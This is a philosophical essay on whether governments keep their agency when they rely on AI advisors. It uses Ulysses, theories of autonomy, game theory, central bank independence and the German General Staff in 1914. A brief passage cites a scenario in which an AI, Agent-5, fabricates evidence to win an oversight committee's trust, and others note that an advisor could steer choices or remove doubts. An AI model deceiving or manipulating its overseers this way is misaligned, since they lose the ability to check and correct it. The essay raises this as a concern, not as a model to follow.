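People sometimes follow their own earlier decisions even when they now want something else, and hardly anyone would call that a loss of agency. The usual example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs to be released, and he stops their ears with wax. When he begs as they row past, they tie him tighter.

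The political theorist Jon Elster took the story as the title of an essay in 1979. Elster (2009) recalls in *Preface and Acknowledgments* that the essay tried to characterise self-binding and illustrate it with examples from human and even animal behaviour. On his definition, as given by Verbeek (2007), a person binds herself if she acts now in a way that leaves her only some of the later options she would otherwise have had. Ulysses could have sailed on or steered for the Sirens, but the ropes left him able only to sail on. Elster thought Ulysses needed the ropes because willpower would not be enough. On Elster's account, preferring one thing to another means choosing it when offered both, so once Ulysses prefers the Sirens, he will go to them if he can.

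In a lecture published as *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They should trust his earlier self because he foresaw the begging and explained in advance why they should ignore it. An earlier order doesn't automatically outrank a later one, since people often know more later on. If Ulysses had shouted that there were rocks ahead, the crew would have done well to listen. An instruction deserves less loyalty in a situation that the person giving it didn't foresee. If a council resolved in January never to overrule its advisor in a crisis, and in June the advisor recommended something that nobody had imagined in January, the resolution would be a poor reason to follow the recommendation.

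The ropes also have no judgement. They can only hold Ulysses in place, as he wanted, whereas an AI advisor has to produce a new recommendation in each crisis. So the story directly supports fixed rules, such as a rule that no ship may fire until the council has voted twice, but supports open-ended delegation only by extension. A government that gives an independent central bank control of interest rates both binds itself, by giving up the option to set them, and delegates the decision to people with judgement.

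The goddess Circe is the closest thing to an AI advisor in the story. She warns Ulysses about the Sirens and tells him what to do, and he cannot check what she says. She has also turned some of his crew into pigs, so he has reason to distrust her. He follows her advice closely, but nobody thinks she has taken command of the ship, partly because his aims, to get home and if possible to hear the song, are plainly his own. People would judge the case differently if she had invented the Sirens to send the ship along a route that suited her.

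Bratman has a less dramatic account of how earlier decisions govern later ones. People have limited time to think, he argues, so they settle on partial plans, fill in the details as they go, and don't reopen the plans without a reason. A woman who decides in March to visit her sister in July doesn't ask herself every morning whether to go. She books a train, and when she boards it, the trip is her own doing even though she made the main decision months before. A council's standing decision to use an AI advisor could be a plan like this, with each recommendation filling in a detail.

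This fits delegation better than the mast does, because the planner can still change her mind. But it fits less well the more of the plan the advisor fills in. If the woman planned to visit her sister and a travel agent chose the train, the trip is still hers. If she planned to go wherever the agent sent her, her plan contained little for the trip to carry out.

### Endorsement and manipulation

In the 1970s, Gerald Dworkin and Harry Frankfurt, who shaped much of the modern debate about personal autonomy, tried to say what makes a desire someone's own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* summarises their answer, which is that people have desires about their desires, and a desire is their own when they approve of having it. A minister who wants to follow her advisor's recommendation, and on reflection approves of wanting to, acts autonomously when she follows it. She doesn't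 act autonomously if she would rather be someone who read the reports but keeps giving in because it is late.

Vice (1999) reports that Dworkin set two conditions for autonomy. Authenticity requires that a person identify with her beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection. Procedural independence requires that no influence has made this reflection alien to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he later dropped the explicit requirement of identification and required, among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire. The revised version suits a busy council, which can't reflect on every recommendation but can keep the ability to ask whether it still wants to delegate the analysis.

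Procedural independence matters because someone can manufacture another person's endorsement. A hypnotist could make a person both want something and approve of wanting it. Similarly, the members of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* trust Agent-5 sincerely and on reflection, but Agent-5 fabricated the evidence they reflect on, so their endorsement isn't independent, though it could be authentic.

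A milder version of this problem can arise without anyone lying. Suppose a council reviews its reliance on an AI advisor every year, and bases the review mainly on the advisor's report on its own performance. The members' approval then depends on the thing they are approving. Critics of Dworkin and Frankfurt raised a related problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a regress. If a desire is someone's own because she endorses it, her endorsement would seem to need an endorsement too, and so on. Frankfurt replied that the series can stop when she commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. But a persuasive advisor could be very good at removing reservations. It would be more useful for a council to base its approval on evidence that the advisor didn't supply, such as a review by people who never use it.

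Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly lack autonomy. The philosopher John Christman proposed also considering how a person came to have a desire, so that a brainwashed person would not count as autonomous. His theory has trouble with a person who freely chooses to give up her autonomy, because there need be nothing wrong with how she came to make that choice.

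### Mill's slavery contract

The standard example of such a choice, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is a person selling himself into slavery. Mill opposed interfering with people's choices for their own good, but he thought the law should refuse to enforce this contract. The reason for leaving people's choices alone is to respect their liberty, and someone who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments against interference in Mill, one about its consequences and one about the absolute value of free choice. He thinks even the second permits some paternalism, because someone who values free choice above all else has a reason to prevent a choice that would end it.

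*What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* considers a "rather rarefied, theoretical form of slavery", the sort of practice it says Dworkin appeals to. A theoretical case is more useful here than a historical one because we can suppose that the would-be slave has thought about it for years, is free of manipulation, and correctly expects to live better under a master who decides everything wisely. Signing is an exercise of his agency, but it leaves him with almost none.

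So the endorsement reply needs more than free endorsement at the start. Its defenders can answer that most delegation is nothing like slavery because the principal can take it back. The crew untie Ulysses once the Sirens are behind them, and a patient can change doctors. Defenders can sensibly limit their claim to such cases, but then somebody has to check whether the principal really can take the decision back. A contract with an AI advisor might allow the council to cancel with a month's notice, but that right is of little use if all the council's analysts left years ago.

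States also differ from Mill's slave, who binds only himself when he sells himself, because the people who commit a state to an AI system may not be the ones who live with the result. The ministers who sign will leave office, and in thirty years the voters will include many people who had not been born at the time.

### Two states that would both rather not delegate

In the cases so far, the principal had time to choose and faced no rivals. The trap argument is about leaders with rivals, and a simple game shows how rivalry affects endorsement. Two states each choose either to refrain, which keeps people in charge of analysis but slows decisions, or to delegate, which means acting on AI advice that nobody can check in time. The first number in each cell is the first state's payoff.

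| | Second state refrains | Second state delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First state refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First state delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second state refrains, the first gets 4 by delegating and 3 by refraining. If the second delegates, the first gets 2 by delegating and 1 by refraining. So whatever its rival does, the first state does better by delegating, and the same is true of the second. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states delegate and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained.

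Each government could meet every condition discussed so far. Its council might debate for months, understand the table perfectly, face no manipulation and vote to delegate for reasons all its members accept. Yet neither government has chosen a world where both delegate over one where both refrain.

Someone who makes the trap argument could compare these states to the victim in one of Wolff's examples, who hands over his wallet at gunpoint because the alternative is worse. He has a choice and a good reason, but few people would say he was exercising his freedom. Someone who makes the endorsement reply could instead compare them to a householder who buys a lock. She buys it only because there are burglars and would prefer a town without them, but the decision is still her own.

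Which comparison is better depends on what happens to a state that refuses. The payoffs in the table only rank the outcomes, so a payoff of 1 could mean conquest or a slightly worse position in a fishing dispute. If refusing means conquest, the state has no real alternative, and its endorsement amounts to little more than understanding why it has to give in. A state that would only lose some fish by refusing does have a choice. The table is the same in both cases, so the structure of the game alone doesn't defeat the endorsement reply.

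Real states also have more than two options. A government that feels forced to use AI advice may still be able to choose the advisor, set its mandate, keep some human analysts and exclude certain decisions altogether.

The joint result is harder to defend as anyone's choice. Each state chooses only its own policy, and the outcome depends on both. The people of the two countries might all prefer that both governments refrain, but no institution exists through which they could decide this together. They never had that ability, so delegating hasn't taken it away. The endorsement reply can therefore still hold as an account of what each state does on its own, but it gives no reason to think that people have chosen, or would endorse, a world where every government relies on AI advisors. The states would need an agreement to choose the outcome jointly.

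Even Wolff thought that self-interested competitors could remain autonomous under common rules if each of them accepted the rules. In an idealised free market, for instance, businessmen try to ruin each other but support the ban on restraint of trade, because each believes that he is better off inside the system and that loosening the ban would eventually harm him. Two states that sign a treaty are unanimous in the same way, but their citizens are not, and Wolff doubted that a government elected in the usual way could agree to anything on their behalf.

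But signing a treaty doesn't change the payoffs, so each state would still gain by secretly delegating while the other refrained. Suppose the payoffs measure amounts and don't only rank the outcomes. Delegating always gains a state 1, so a penalty of more than 1 would remove the temptation. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the penalty has to be more than 4.

The states could also enforce the treaty themselves if they expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose that each refrains until the other delegates, and from then on always delegates. A state that cheats gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round, while one that keeps the treaty gets 3 each time. If *d* is the chance that there will be another round, keeping the treaty is at least as good when

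3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. The states can keep each other honest if another round is at least as likely as not, provided that each notices when the other cheats.

Violations would be hard to notice, because a council that studies every recommendation and agrees looks the same from outside as one that approves without reading, and governments don't let rivals watch their security meetings. A treaty might work better if it covered things that inspectors can see, such as how many human analysts each side employs or whether its forces observe a fixed delay between an assessment and an attack. The states would also have to sign it before they let their analysts go, because without analysts neither could keep a promise not to delegate.

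## What do independent central banks show?

In many democracies, a central bank sets interest rates. Lowering them tends to raise prices, but also output and employment for a while, so a politician facing an election would find this power very useful. Yet central bank officials don't take orders from ministers and are hard to dismiss. Few people conclude that these countries have stopped governing themselves, so central banks look like a good example for the endorsement reply. Economists even argue that a government can get more of what it wants by delegating this decision.

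### How giving up a decision can help

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the reasoning with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, but once houses exist, its best option is to pay for dams and levees to protect them. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for flood protection it never wanted to provide. It would have done better with a law against building on the plain, or with no power to build dams.

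The government in this story makes no mistake. Its problem is that people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow, and today's government can't bind tomorrow's. Kydland and Prescott say their argument doesn't depend on policymakers being short-sighted or ignorant of their policies' effects. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, adds that the result holds even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require a conflict of interest either.

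Inflation creates the same problem. Firms and workers agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and output rises. A government that wants more output is therefore tempted to cause unexpected inflation, but people know about the temptation and allow for it.

The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon analysed a model of this kind in 1983. In a simple version, society wants to make this loss as small as possible:

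aπ² + (b(π − πᵉ) − k)².

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, and k is how much output society wants above the normal level. The number b measures how much output a surprise creates, and a measures how much society dislikes inflation compared with missing its output target. The model runs as follows:

1. People form their expectation, πᵉ.
2. The government takes πᵉ as given and picks the inflation rate with the smallest loss, which is π = b(bπᵉ + k)/(a + b²).
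3. People can work out step 2 for themselves, so they expect exactly what the government will do. Setting πᵉ equal to π gives π = bk/a.

Suppose b = 1, k = 2 and a = 0.5, with inflation and output in percentage points. Inflation is then 4%, and there is no extra output because nobody is surprised.

| People expect | Government delivers | Extra output | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 4 |
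| 0% | 1.33% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 4% | 4% | 0 | 12 |
| 4% | 0% | −4 | 36 |

The government would like people to believe a promise of zero inflation, since that would cut the loss from 12 to 4. But if people did believe it, the government could cut the loss further, to 1.33, by breaking the promise. So people don't believe it, and once they expect 4% inflation, a government that delivered zero would cause a deep recession.

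In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed solving this by handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker has a = 2, inflation is only 1%. Output is unchanged, and society's loss, measured with its own a of 0.5, falls from 12 to 4.5. For this to work, people need to believe that the finance minister can't overrule the banker, but the banker doesn't need to be cleverer than the minister.

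Rogoff also explained why the banker shouldn't be too strict. Suppose that every year some event, such as a jump in oil prices or a good harvest, either lowers output by 3 points or raises it by 3, with equal chances. The decision-maker learns which it is after people have formed their expectations, and can soften a bad year by allowing more inflation. In a bad year, output falls by 1 point if society decides for itself, by 2 under the banker with a = 2, and by 3 under the strictest banker, who cares only about inflation. Society's average loss is 15 if it decides for itself, 9 with the moderate banker and 13 with the strictest one. If the shocks were twice as large, delegating to the strictest banker would be much worse than not delegating.

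### Tucker's conditions for delegating

A government could use this argument to justify far too much delegation, because politicians are tempted to break promises about nearly everything. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, who held senior posts at the Bank of England until 2013, tried to work out where delegation should stop. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his principles and applies them to American regulators.

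Tucker considers agencies that choose how to pursue a goal the legislature sets in a mandate. He denies that a need for expertise alone justifies such an agency, because experts can advise elected politicians and leave the decision to them. By that reasoning, an AI advisor is an alternative to delegating power. But this distinction between advising and deciding holds only if politicians can do something other than approve the advice. If they can't, Tucker's conditions for delegation should arguably apply to the advisor too.

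He thinks a legislature should delegate to an independent agency only after wide public debate and only if seven conditions hold. Setting interest rates meets most of them, while advising the national security council in the island crisis meets few.

| Tucker's condition | Setting interest rates | AI advice in the island crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Mostly, as low and stable inflation | Hardly, since keeping the island and avoiding war conflict |
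| Society's preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Mostly | The cost is major, but public opinion may shift within days |
| The government has trouble committing itself to a policy | Yes | Usually not the main problem |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Yes for ordinary interest rates | Uncertain, and secrecy keeps most experts out |
| The agency makes no big choices about distribution, values or political power | Disputed | No, because someone must weigh the island against a risk of war |
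| The legislature can oversee the agency and the policy | Yes | Only with access to secret records |
| Public esteem helps hold officials to the goal | Yes | Nobody knows whether an AI system would respond to esteem |

The verdicts depend on the task. An AI system that forecasts tax revenue for a finance ministry would do much better than one that advises on blockades, because its goal is clear and outsiders can check its forecasts.

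Real central banks don't fit the conditions perfectly either. Tucker wants an agency with several goals to have them ranked by priority, but the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, has to pursue both employment and stable prices, which are unranked. Money and Banking still finds the case for the Federal Reserve's independence compelling, partly because the bank has publicly explained how it interprets its goals. Money and Banking expresses more reservations about the bank's emergency lending and its newer tools, whose effects economists understand less well.

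Tucker also sets out rules for designing an agency. A committee should make the decisions, with one vote per member and long, staggered terms so that no single politician can fill it with allies. The agency should publish the principles it will follow, along with data that let others test its forecasts afterwards. If politicians may override the agency, the law should state that power openly, and they should have to tell the legislature when they use it.

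His rules for emergencies matter most for AI advisors. Under them, an agency should try to consult the main elected representatives before it does something that is technically legal but that legislators never contemplated. Only the legislature, or ministers using powers it has given them, should extend the agency's powers. The agency should also plan in detail beforehand how it might use the powers it already has. A council could apply these rules by listing in advance the kinds of crisis its advisor is meant for and requiring a slower procedure for any other kind. The list would have to be fairly specific, because people with a six-hour deadline will be tempted to decide that their crisis is on it.

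### How central banks outgrew their mandates

Central banks faced an emergency of this kind in the financial crisis of 2007–8. Jens van 't Klooster (2019), in a review of *Unelected Power*, describes how they took on jobs that their legal mandates barely provided for. They made emergency loans to banks, and so decided which ones would survive. The Federal Reserve became a lender of last resort to the global financial system. The European Central Bank supported governments and asked them to deregulate their labour markets in return. Central banks also began quantitative easing, buying huge amounts of government bonds and other assets to push up inflation.

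These purchases raised the value of assets, which mostly belong to the rich. The Bank of England estimated that its programme added around £3,000 to the wealth of the poorest tenth of UK households, while the wealthiest households gained an average of £350,000. An elected government that proposed sharing out money this way would have faced demands to justify it. The policy may still have been right, since a deeper recession might have hurt poor households more. But the gap shows that pursuing a narrow goal can involve large choices about who gets what.

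Van 't Klooster doubts that any central bank can avoid such choices. Even in ordinary times, it fights inflation by slowing growth and keeping some people out of work, and no formula settles how many. A more detailed mandate would help, but a legislature that rewrote it every few months would destroy the bank's independence. So the mandate has to stay general, and officials have to fill in the rest. He adds that the Federal Reserve's choices affect people worldwide, most of whom have no say in them.

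Van 't Klooster also thinks Tucker asks for too much. The principles contain between 17 and more than 40 conditions, depending on how one counts, and Tucker presents them as necessary. It is hard to believe that a central bank would lose its legitimacy because its society was bad at bestowing prestige. Van 't Klooster finds it more plausible that the conditions are jointly sufficient, so that an agency meeting all of them is legitimate and one that fails a few might be too. On this reading, the blanks and doubts in the table's AI column are reasons for more care, but they don't prove that a council may never rely on an AI advisor.

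Tucker accepts that the purchases had distributional effects, but he holds elected governments ultimately responsible for them. He wants legislatures to revise mandates more often. He also wants central bankers to ask for revisions and to hand important choices back when an emergency takes them beyond their mandate. This is sensible, but it depends on officials recognising where their mandate ends and being willing to give up power just when they are being asked to use it.

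Central banks gained these powers mostly because they could act quickly and legislatures could not. This is uncomfortably close to the trap argument, and it happened even though the delegates were human and had published mandates and regular hearings. An AI advisor would probably do most of its important work in emergencies, so its role could grow in the same way. A council that bought one to track ships might, within the first night of a crisis, also be asking it about sanctions, evacuation and the wording of an ultimatum.

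### A different reason to delegate

The inflation argument gives little support to relying on AI advice. Suppose the finance ministry in the example keeps control of interest rates and acquires a perfect AI advisor. People expect 4% inflation, so the advisor correctly recommends 4% inflation, because any other level would make the loss larger. The ministry follows the advice every year and the loss stays at 12. Better analysis doesn't reduce the loss, because the ministry's problem is that it can't commit itself to lower inflation in advance.

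The council in the island crisis has roughly the opposite problem. It may not want to break a promise, but it doesn't know enough and can't learn enough in six hours. It keeps the right to reject the advice, so using the advisor doesn't commit it to anything.

The two cases also differ in what makes a good delegate. Rogoff's banker is useful because her preferences differ from society's, but in Aghion and Tirole's model, differing interests only make the principal worse off. So a council can't defend an advisor with unusual values by noting that central bankers are stricter about inflation than voters. Society can predict what a strict banker will do and choose how strict she should be, whereas the council may not know which way its advisor is biased.

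Some conflicts do involve commitment. If the rival sends its ships only because it expects the council to back down, the council might prevent the voyage by handing control of its response to an automatic system that it couldn't overrule. The flood plain example works the same way. But such a system would have formal authority to act, so it would no longer be an advisor, and the council couldn't stop it from responding if it mistook a fishing fleet for warships.

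A central bank is also much easier to judge. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, so a bank that aimed at 2% and delivered 8% couldn't hide it, and thousands of outside economists study the same figures. They still argue about how much of the result was the bank's doing, but the council has far less evidence to use. It may face one serious crisis in five years, and most of the record will be secret.

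Central banks give the endorsement reply some support, though less than it first seems. They are a clear counterexample to the claim that people lose their agency whenever they stop making a decision themselves. A society that moves from 12 to 4.5 by its own measure, for a reason it can state beforehand, has used its agency well. But that society doesn't have to believe that the banker has better judgement, and it can see within a few years whether the arrangement works. A council that relies on an AI advisor has to trust the advisor's judgement, often without results to justify that trust.

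### What it takes to get the power back

People who defend central banks against the charge of abdication usually add that the legislature can take the power back. American history shows that it can, and that doing so can be harmful. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts recounts how Congress decided during the Revolutionary War to "tie its own hands" by setting up a bank under private directors, after printing so much money that the currency became almost worthless. Congress let the charter of the next bank, the First Bank of the United States, expire in 1811, and regretted it enough to create another bank five years later. President Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of that bank's charter in 1832. The country then went without a central bank for about 80 years, through financial panics in 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907, until Congress created the Federal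 Reserve in 1913.

Congress could still end the Federal Reserve's independence by passing a law. Governors now serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove one only "for cause". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that Congress could let the president dismiss governors freely or protect them further by listing the permitted grounds. The president also has some influence through appointments. The Senate approved President Donald Trump's choice of chair, Kevin Warsh, a month before the ruling, as News From The States reported.

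Trump tried to go further in August 2025, when he announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs until 2038, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. She denies it. No president had fired a governor before, and Rugaber (2026) notes in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* that Trump had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates. The Justice Department also tried to investigate Warsh's predecessor, Jerome Powell, over testimony about a building renovation, but a judge threw out the subpoenas and the department later dropped the case.

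Cook sued, and a court kept her in office. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she could stay while the case continued, because Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. The majority also held that "cause" sets a substantial threshold and that the governors' protection is constitutional. On the same day, the court let presidents fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, despite laws that require a cause (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). Congress had meant those agencies to be independent too, so the terms a legislature sets when it delegates may not last, even if the legislature still supports them.

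The court didn't decide whether Trump has cause to remove Cook, and it left him free to try again with a proper procedure. On 9 October he set up a "committee of inquiry" (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort*, 2026). Its three members are his top economic adviser and two other people he has chosen for senior posts. In November both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit (Raw Story, *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks*, 2026). Cook has since declined to attend the committee's hearing, which is set for 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026). Her lawyer calls the committee a façade for a decision already made, and officials have threatened to go ahead without her (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook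 refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). As of early December 2026, Cook is still a governor.

Congress delegated this power to the central bank and can take it back by an open vote. The dispute is over whether the president can get much of the same result alone, by removing governors one at a time. Saying that the government can take the power back is therefore incomplete without specifying who can do so and by what procedure. The same applies to an AI advisor. If only the head of government can change its instructions, the rest of the council may have lost control of it even though a human still controls it.

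The obstacles to Trump removing a governor also serve a purpose. Roberts argues that if any misstep could be a pretext for removal, governors would vote with that in mind. In the inflation model, a banker who fears dismissal would choose what the government wants, people would expect it, and inflation would return to 4%. A central bank works only if its power is fairly hard to take back. This reason for making dismissal hard doesn't apply to an AI advisor that supplies knowledge, because its forecasts don't become more accurate when the council finds it harder to dismiss.

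In practice, however, an AI advisor may be harder to replace than a central banker. If Trump removes Cook, he can choose among many economists who know how to do her job, but a council that has let its analysts go may have no replacement for its AI advisor.

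## What do military general staffs show?

A general staff is a permanent body of officers who study possible wars and plan for them. The officers tell a ruler what the enemy might do, what the army can do and how long it would take, and the ruler normally decides whether to fight. That makes a staff a closer match for an AI advisor than a central bank, which makes decisions the government has handed over to it, or an autopilot, which does the steering itself.

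The German General Staff in 1914 is the usual example of a staff that left its ruler little to decide, though historians disagree about how much it limited his choices.

### How the German General Staff worked

Prussia beat Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871, and many people credited the planning of its General Staff. Other great powers then copied the General Staff, according to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning* (2019). Armies had grown to hundreds of thousands of men who travelled by rail, and nobody could arrange the trains, food and ammunition in the few days after a war began, so officers did it beforehand. The staff also collected information about foreign armies and studied past wars, according to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021).

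The staff had many rivals. The Ministry of War controlled the army's organisation and weapons, and the Military Cabinet handled appointments. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, explains that anyone's influence ultimately depended on his standing with the Kaiser, Wilhelm II, who could choose ​both the chief of staff and the chancellor without consulting anyone. Political leaders also rejected the staff's advice, refusing each time chiefs of staff called for a preventive war, in 1875, 1887 and 1905. Alfred von Schlieffen probably lost his post because of the last request.

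But none of these rivals made war plans. Schlieffen's best-known plan, from December 1905, dealt with the danger of fighting France and Russia at once. Most of the army would march through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army in about forty days, and then travel east by rail to fight the Russians. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, left out the Netherlands but kept the basic idea. In 1913 Moltke dropped the Great Eastern Deployment, the alternative plan for sending the main force against Russia. From then on, Germany had no current plan for fighting Russia without attacking France first.

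### The Kaiser's request on 1 August 1914

On 1 August 1914 Germany declared war on Russia, and the Kaiser ordered his forces to mobilise. His order, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images as *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, told them to follow the existing mobilisation plans, which meant attacking France. Soon after he signed it, a telegram arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, reporting that Britain would guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France.

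The main source for what happened next is an account Moltke wrote that November, and The Spectator's *General von Moltke's Memoirs* (1923) gives the main exchanges in English. The Kaiser called Moltke back to the palace. "So we simply march with the whole German Army in the East!" he said. Moltke answered that this was impossible because nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. He said that if the Kaiser insisted, he would get a mass of armed men without organisation or supplies. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer.

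Moltke won most of the argument. The Kaiser accepted that the deployment had to go ahead as planned, and Moltke told him that large forces could move east once it was complete. The government replied to London that it gladly accepted the offer, but for technical reasons its troops would still have to assemble on the French border.

Moltke lost the argument about Luxembourg. Under the plan, the 16th Division would occupy the country on the first day of mobilisation to secure its railways. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, objected that this would threaten France and ruin the British offer. The Kaiser told an aide to stop the division, without asking Moltke. When Moltke protested that the army needed those railways, the Kaiser told him to use others. Moltke went back to his rooms, wept, and refused to sign the written order confirming the halt.

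At eleven that night the Kaiser summoned Moltke again and showed him a telegram King George V had sent. Lichnowsky had misunderstood, and Britain had offered no guarantee. "Now you can do what you like!" the Kaiser said, and Moltke sent the division into Luxembourg.

The Kaiser could therefore stop part of the plan with one order, but he couldn't send the army somewhere else without a different plan, and only Moltke's officers could have made one. The Foreign Office had raised the possibility of French neutrality with Moltke in earlier years, but he thought it so unlikely that he advised declaring war on France at once if its attitude was in doubt. Moltke also decided whether Germany would have a plan for fighting Russia alone, a war he thought would never happen.

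A staff can get its way without disobeying or lying by choosing which options to prepare. Suppose a government has five responses to a crisis, which it would rank from best to worst as negotiating, protesting, raising an alert, blockading and attacking. Its staff prefers a blockade and prepares only the blockade and the attack. The government freely chooses the blockade, which is its own fourth choice and the staff's first. The government keeps all of its formal authority, but the staff holds much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

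### Could the army have gone east?

General von Staab, of the staff's railway division, took Moltke's answer as an insult to his office and wrote a book to refute it. According to the historian Barbara Tuchman, quoted on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Staab claimed that with notice on 1 August he could have moved four of the seven armies east by 15 August, leaving three to defend the west. Tuchman describes pages of charts and graphs, but a reader on the site complains that Staab argues in general terms and doesn't work from the details of the old eastern plan.

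Both men were defending their reputations after the event, so neither is an ideal witness. They were also answering different questions, since the Kaiser asked about the whole army and Staab wrote about just over half of it. France had ordered its own mobilisation that day, so sending every soldier east would have left the western border open to an army preparing to fight.

Moltke may therefore have correctly answered the question he was asked and still have given poor advice. A more helpful chief of staff might have told the Kaiser that he couldn't send the whole army, but could perhaps send half of it within two weeks at some risk of chaos. In Moltke's account, nobody asked a railway officer for a second opinion.

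### Did the plans take the decision away?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor argues in *War by Timetable* that the great powers' dependence on railways for mobilisation was a flaw that made war unavoidable once the 1914 crisis set their plans in motion. RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011) describes a similar view in his earlier work, that military planning mostly took the decision away from politicians.

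The German plan depended on Germany getting ready faster than Russia, so each day of Russian preparation made it less likely to succeed. In late July, Moltke, the chief of staff, pressed the chancellor to mobilise first, as his *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* shows. A slower, more defensive plan would have given the diplomats more time. The staff had in effect set the government's deadline years earlier, when it chose a plan that depended on speed.

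In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short negotiations that might have succeeded, but points out that military preparations had started them. Bethmann Hollweg pressed Austria to accept a negotiated settlement at 3 a.m. on 30 July, after learning that Russia had partly mobilised and was probably not bluffing. On 24 and 25 July, Russian ministers had approved preparations that they knew might provoke Germany. In his view, the leaders were taking risks to make each other back down, and they understood fairly well what they were doing. Two other contributors blame Germany more. One of them, Dale Copeland, argues that it preferred a continental war to a local one because it might not get a better chance before Russia grew too strong.

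Politicians also set military convenience aside when they had a reason to. 1914-1918-online notes that the French president, Raymond Poincaré, kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no accidental clash would make France look like the aggressor. Leaders who had lost control to their generals would have been unlikely to manage that.

Mombauer's research suggests that Moltke influenced the decision in a different way. In a review of her book, Seligmann (2001) says that Moltke repeatedly told the Kaiser and the chancellor that Germany could win a war now but could not count on winning one after 1916. Privately, he expected even an immediate war to be long and possibly ruinous, but he kept this from the civilians because he knew they would not want such a war. In 1915 the chancellor's secretary, Kurt Riezler, wrote that Bethmann Hollweg could blame the war on Moltke's answer: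 "He did say yes! We would succeed."

If Mombauer is right, Germany's leaders had a real choice in July 1914 but made it partly for reasons that their advisor Moltke knew were unsound. Still, Seligmann stresses that many of them needed little persuading, and Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969) describes Bethmann Hollweg's policy as a calculated risk of a continental war. The chancellor could probably have found out more. Moltke had tried to stockpile food for a long war, but the Ministry of War, which followed the chancellor's guidelines, had blocked him. Somebody might have asked Moltke why he wanted these supplies when he was promising victory.

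Historians also dispute how rigid the planning was. Terence Zuber has argued that there never was a Schlieffen Plan. Schlieffen's memorandum called for 96 divisions in the west when only 72 were available, and Zuber concludes that it was a bid for a larger army. 1914-1918-online reports that most historians reject this conclusion but agree that German planning changed much more than people once thought. So Moltke lacked an eastern plan because of a fairly recent choice, and a different chief of staff could have kept one up to date. The historian Adolf Gasser thought the choice showed that Germany had decided in 1912 or 1913 against a long peace, and Seligmann finds some support for this in Mombauer's evidence. If Gasser was right, the missing plan was more a result of the decision for war than a cause of it.

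The plans probably did not cause the war on their own. An eastern plan would not have given the Kaiser what he hoped for on 1 August, because the British offer wasn't real. If it had been, the lack of an eastern plan would have mattered a great deal.

The case is awkward for both the endorsement reply and the trap argument. Germany's political leaders had explicitly approved the staff's planning and, according to 1914-1918-online, voluntarily submitted to its authority in this area. By delegating in advance, as the endorsement reply recommends, they lost an option the Kaiser later wanted. Their approval would have been worth more if they had asked which wars the plan would leave Germany unable to fight.

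### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs

US President John F. Kennedy dealt with his military advisors differently in October 1962. On the 16th, aides showed him photographs of Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, favoured a large surprise air strike. Kennedy also leaned towards an air strike on the first day, but within a week he had chosen a naval blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

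Kennedy had several sources of analysis. He gathered officials with different jobs and loyalties into a group that became known as ExComm. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued for a blockade. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, knew Khrushchev personally and could suggest how he might react. Members wrote the case for each course of action and criticised each other's papers. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that they would speak more freely.

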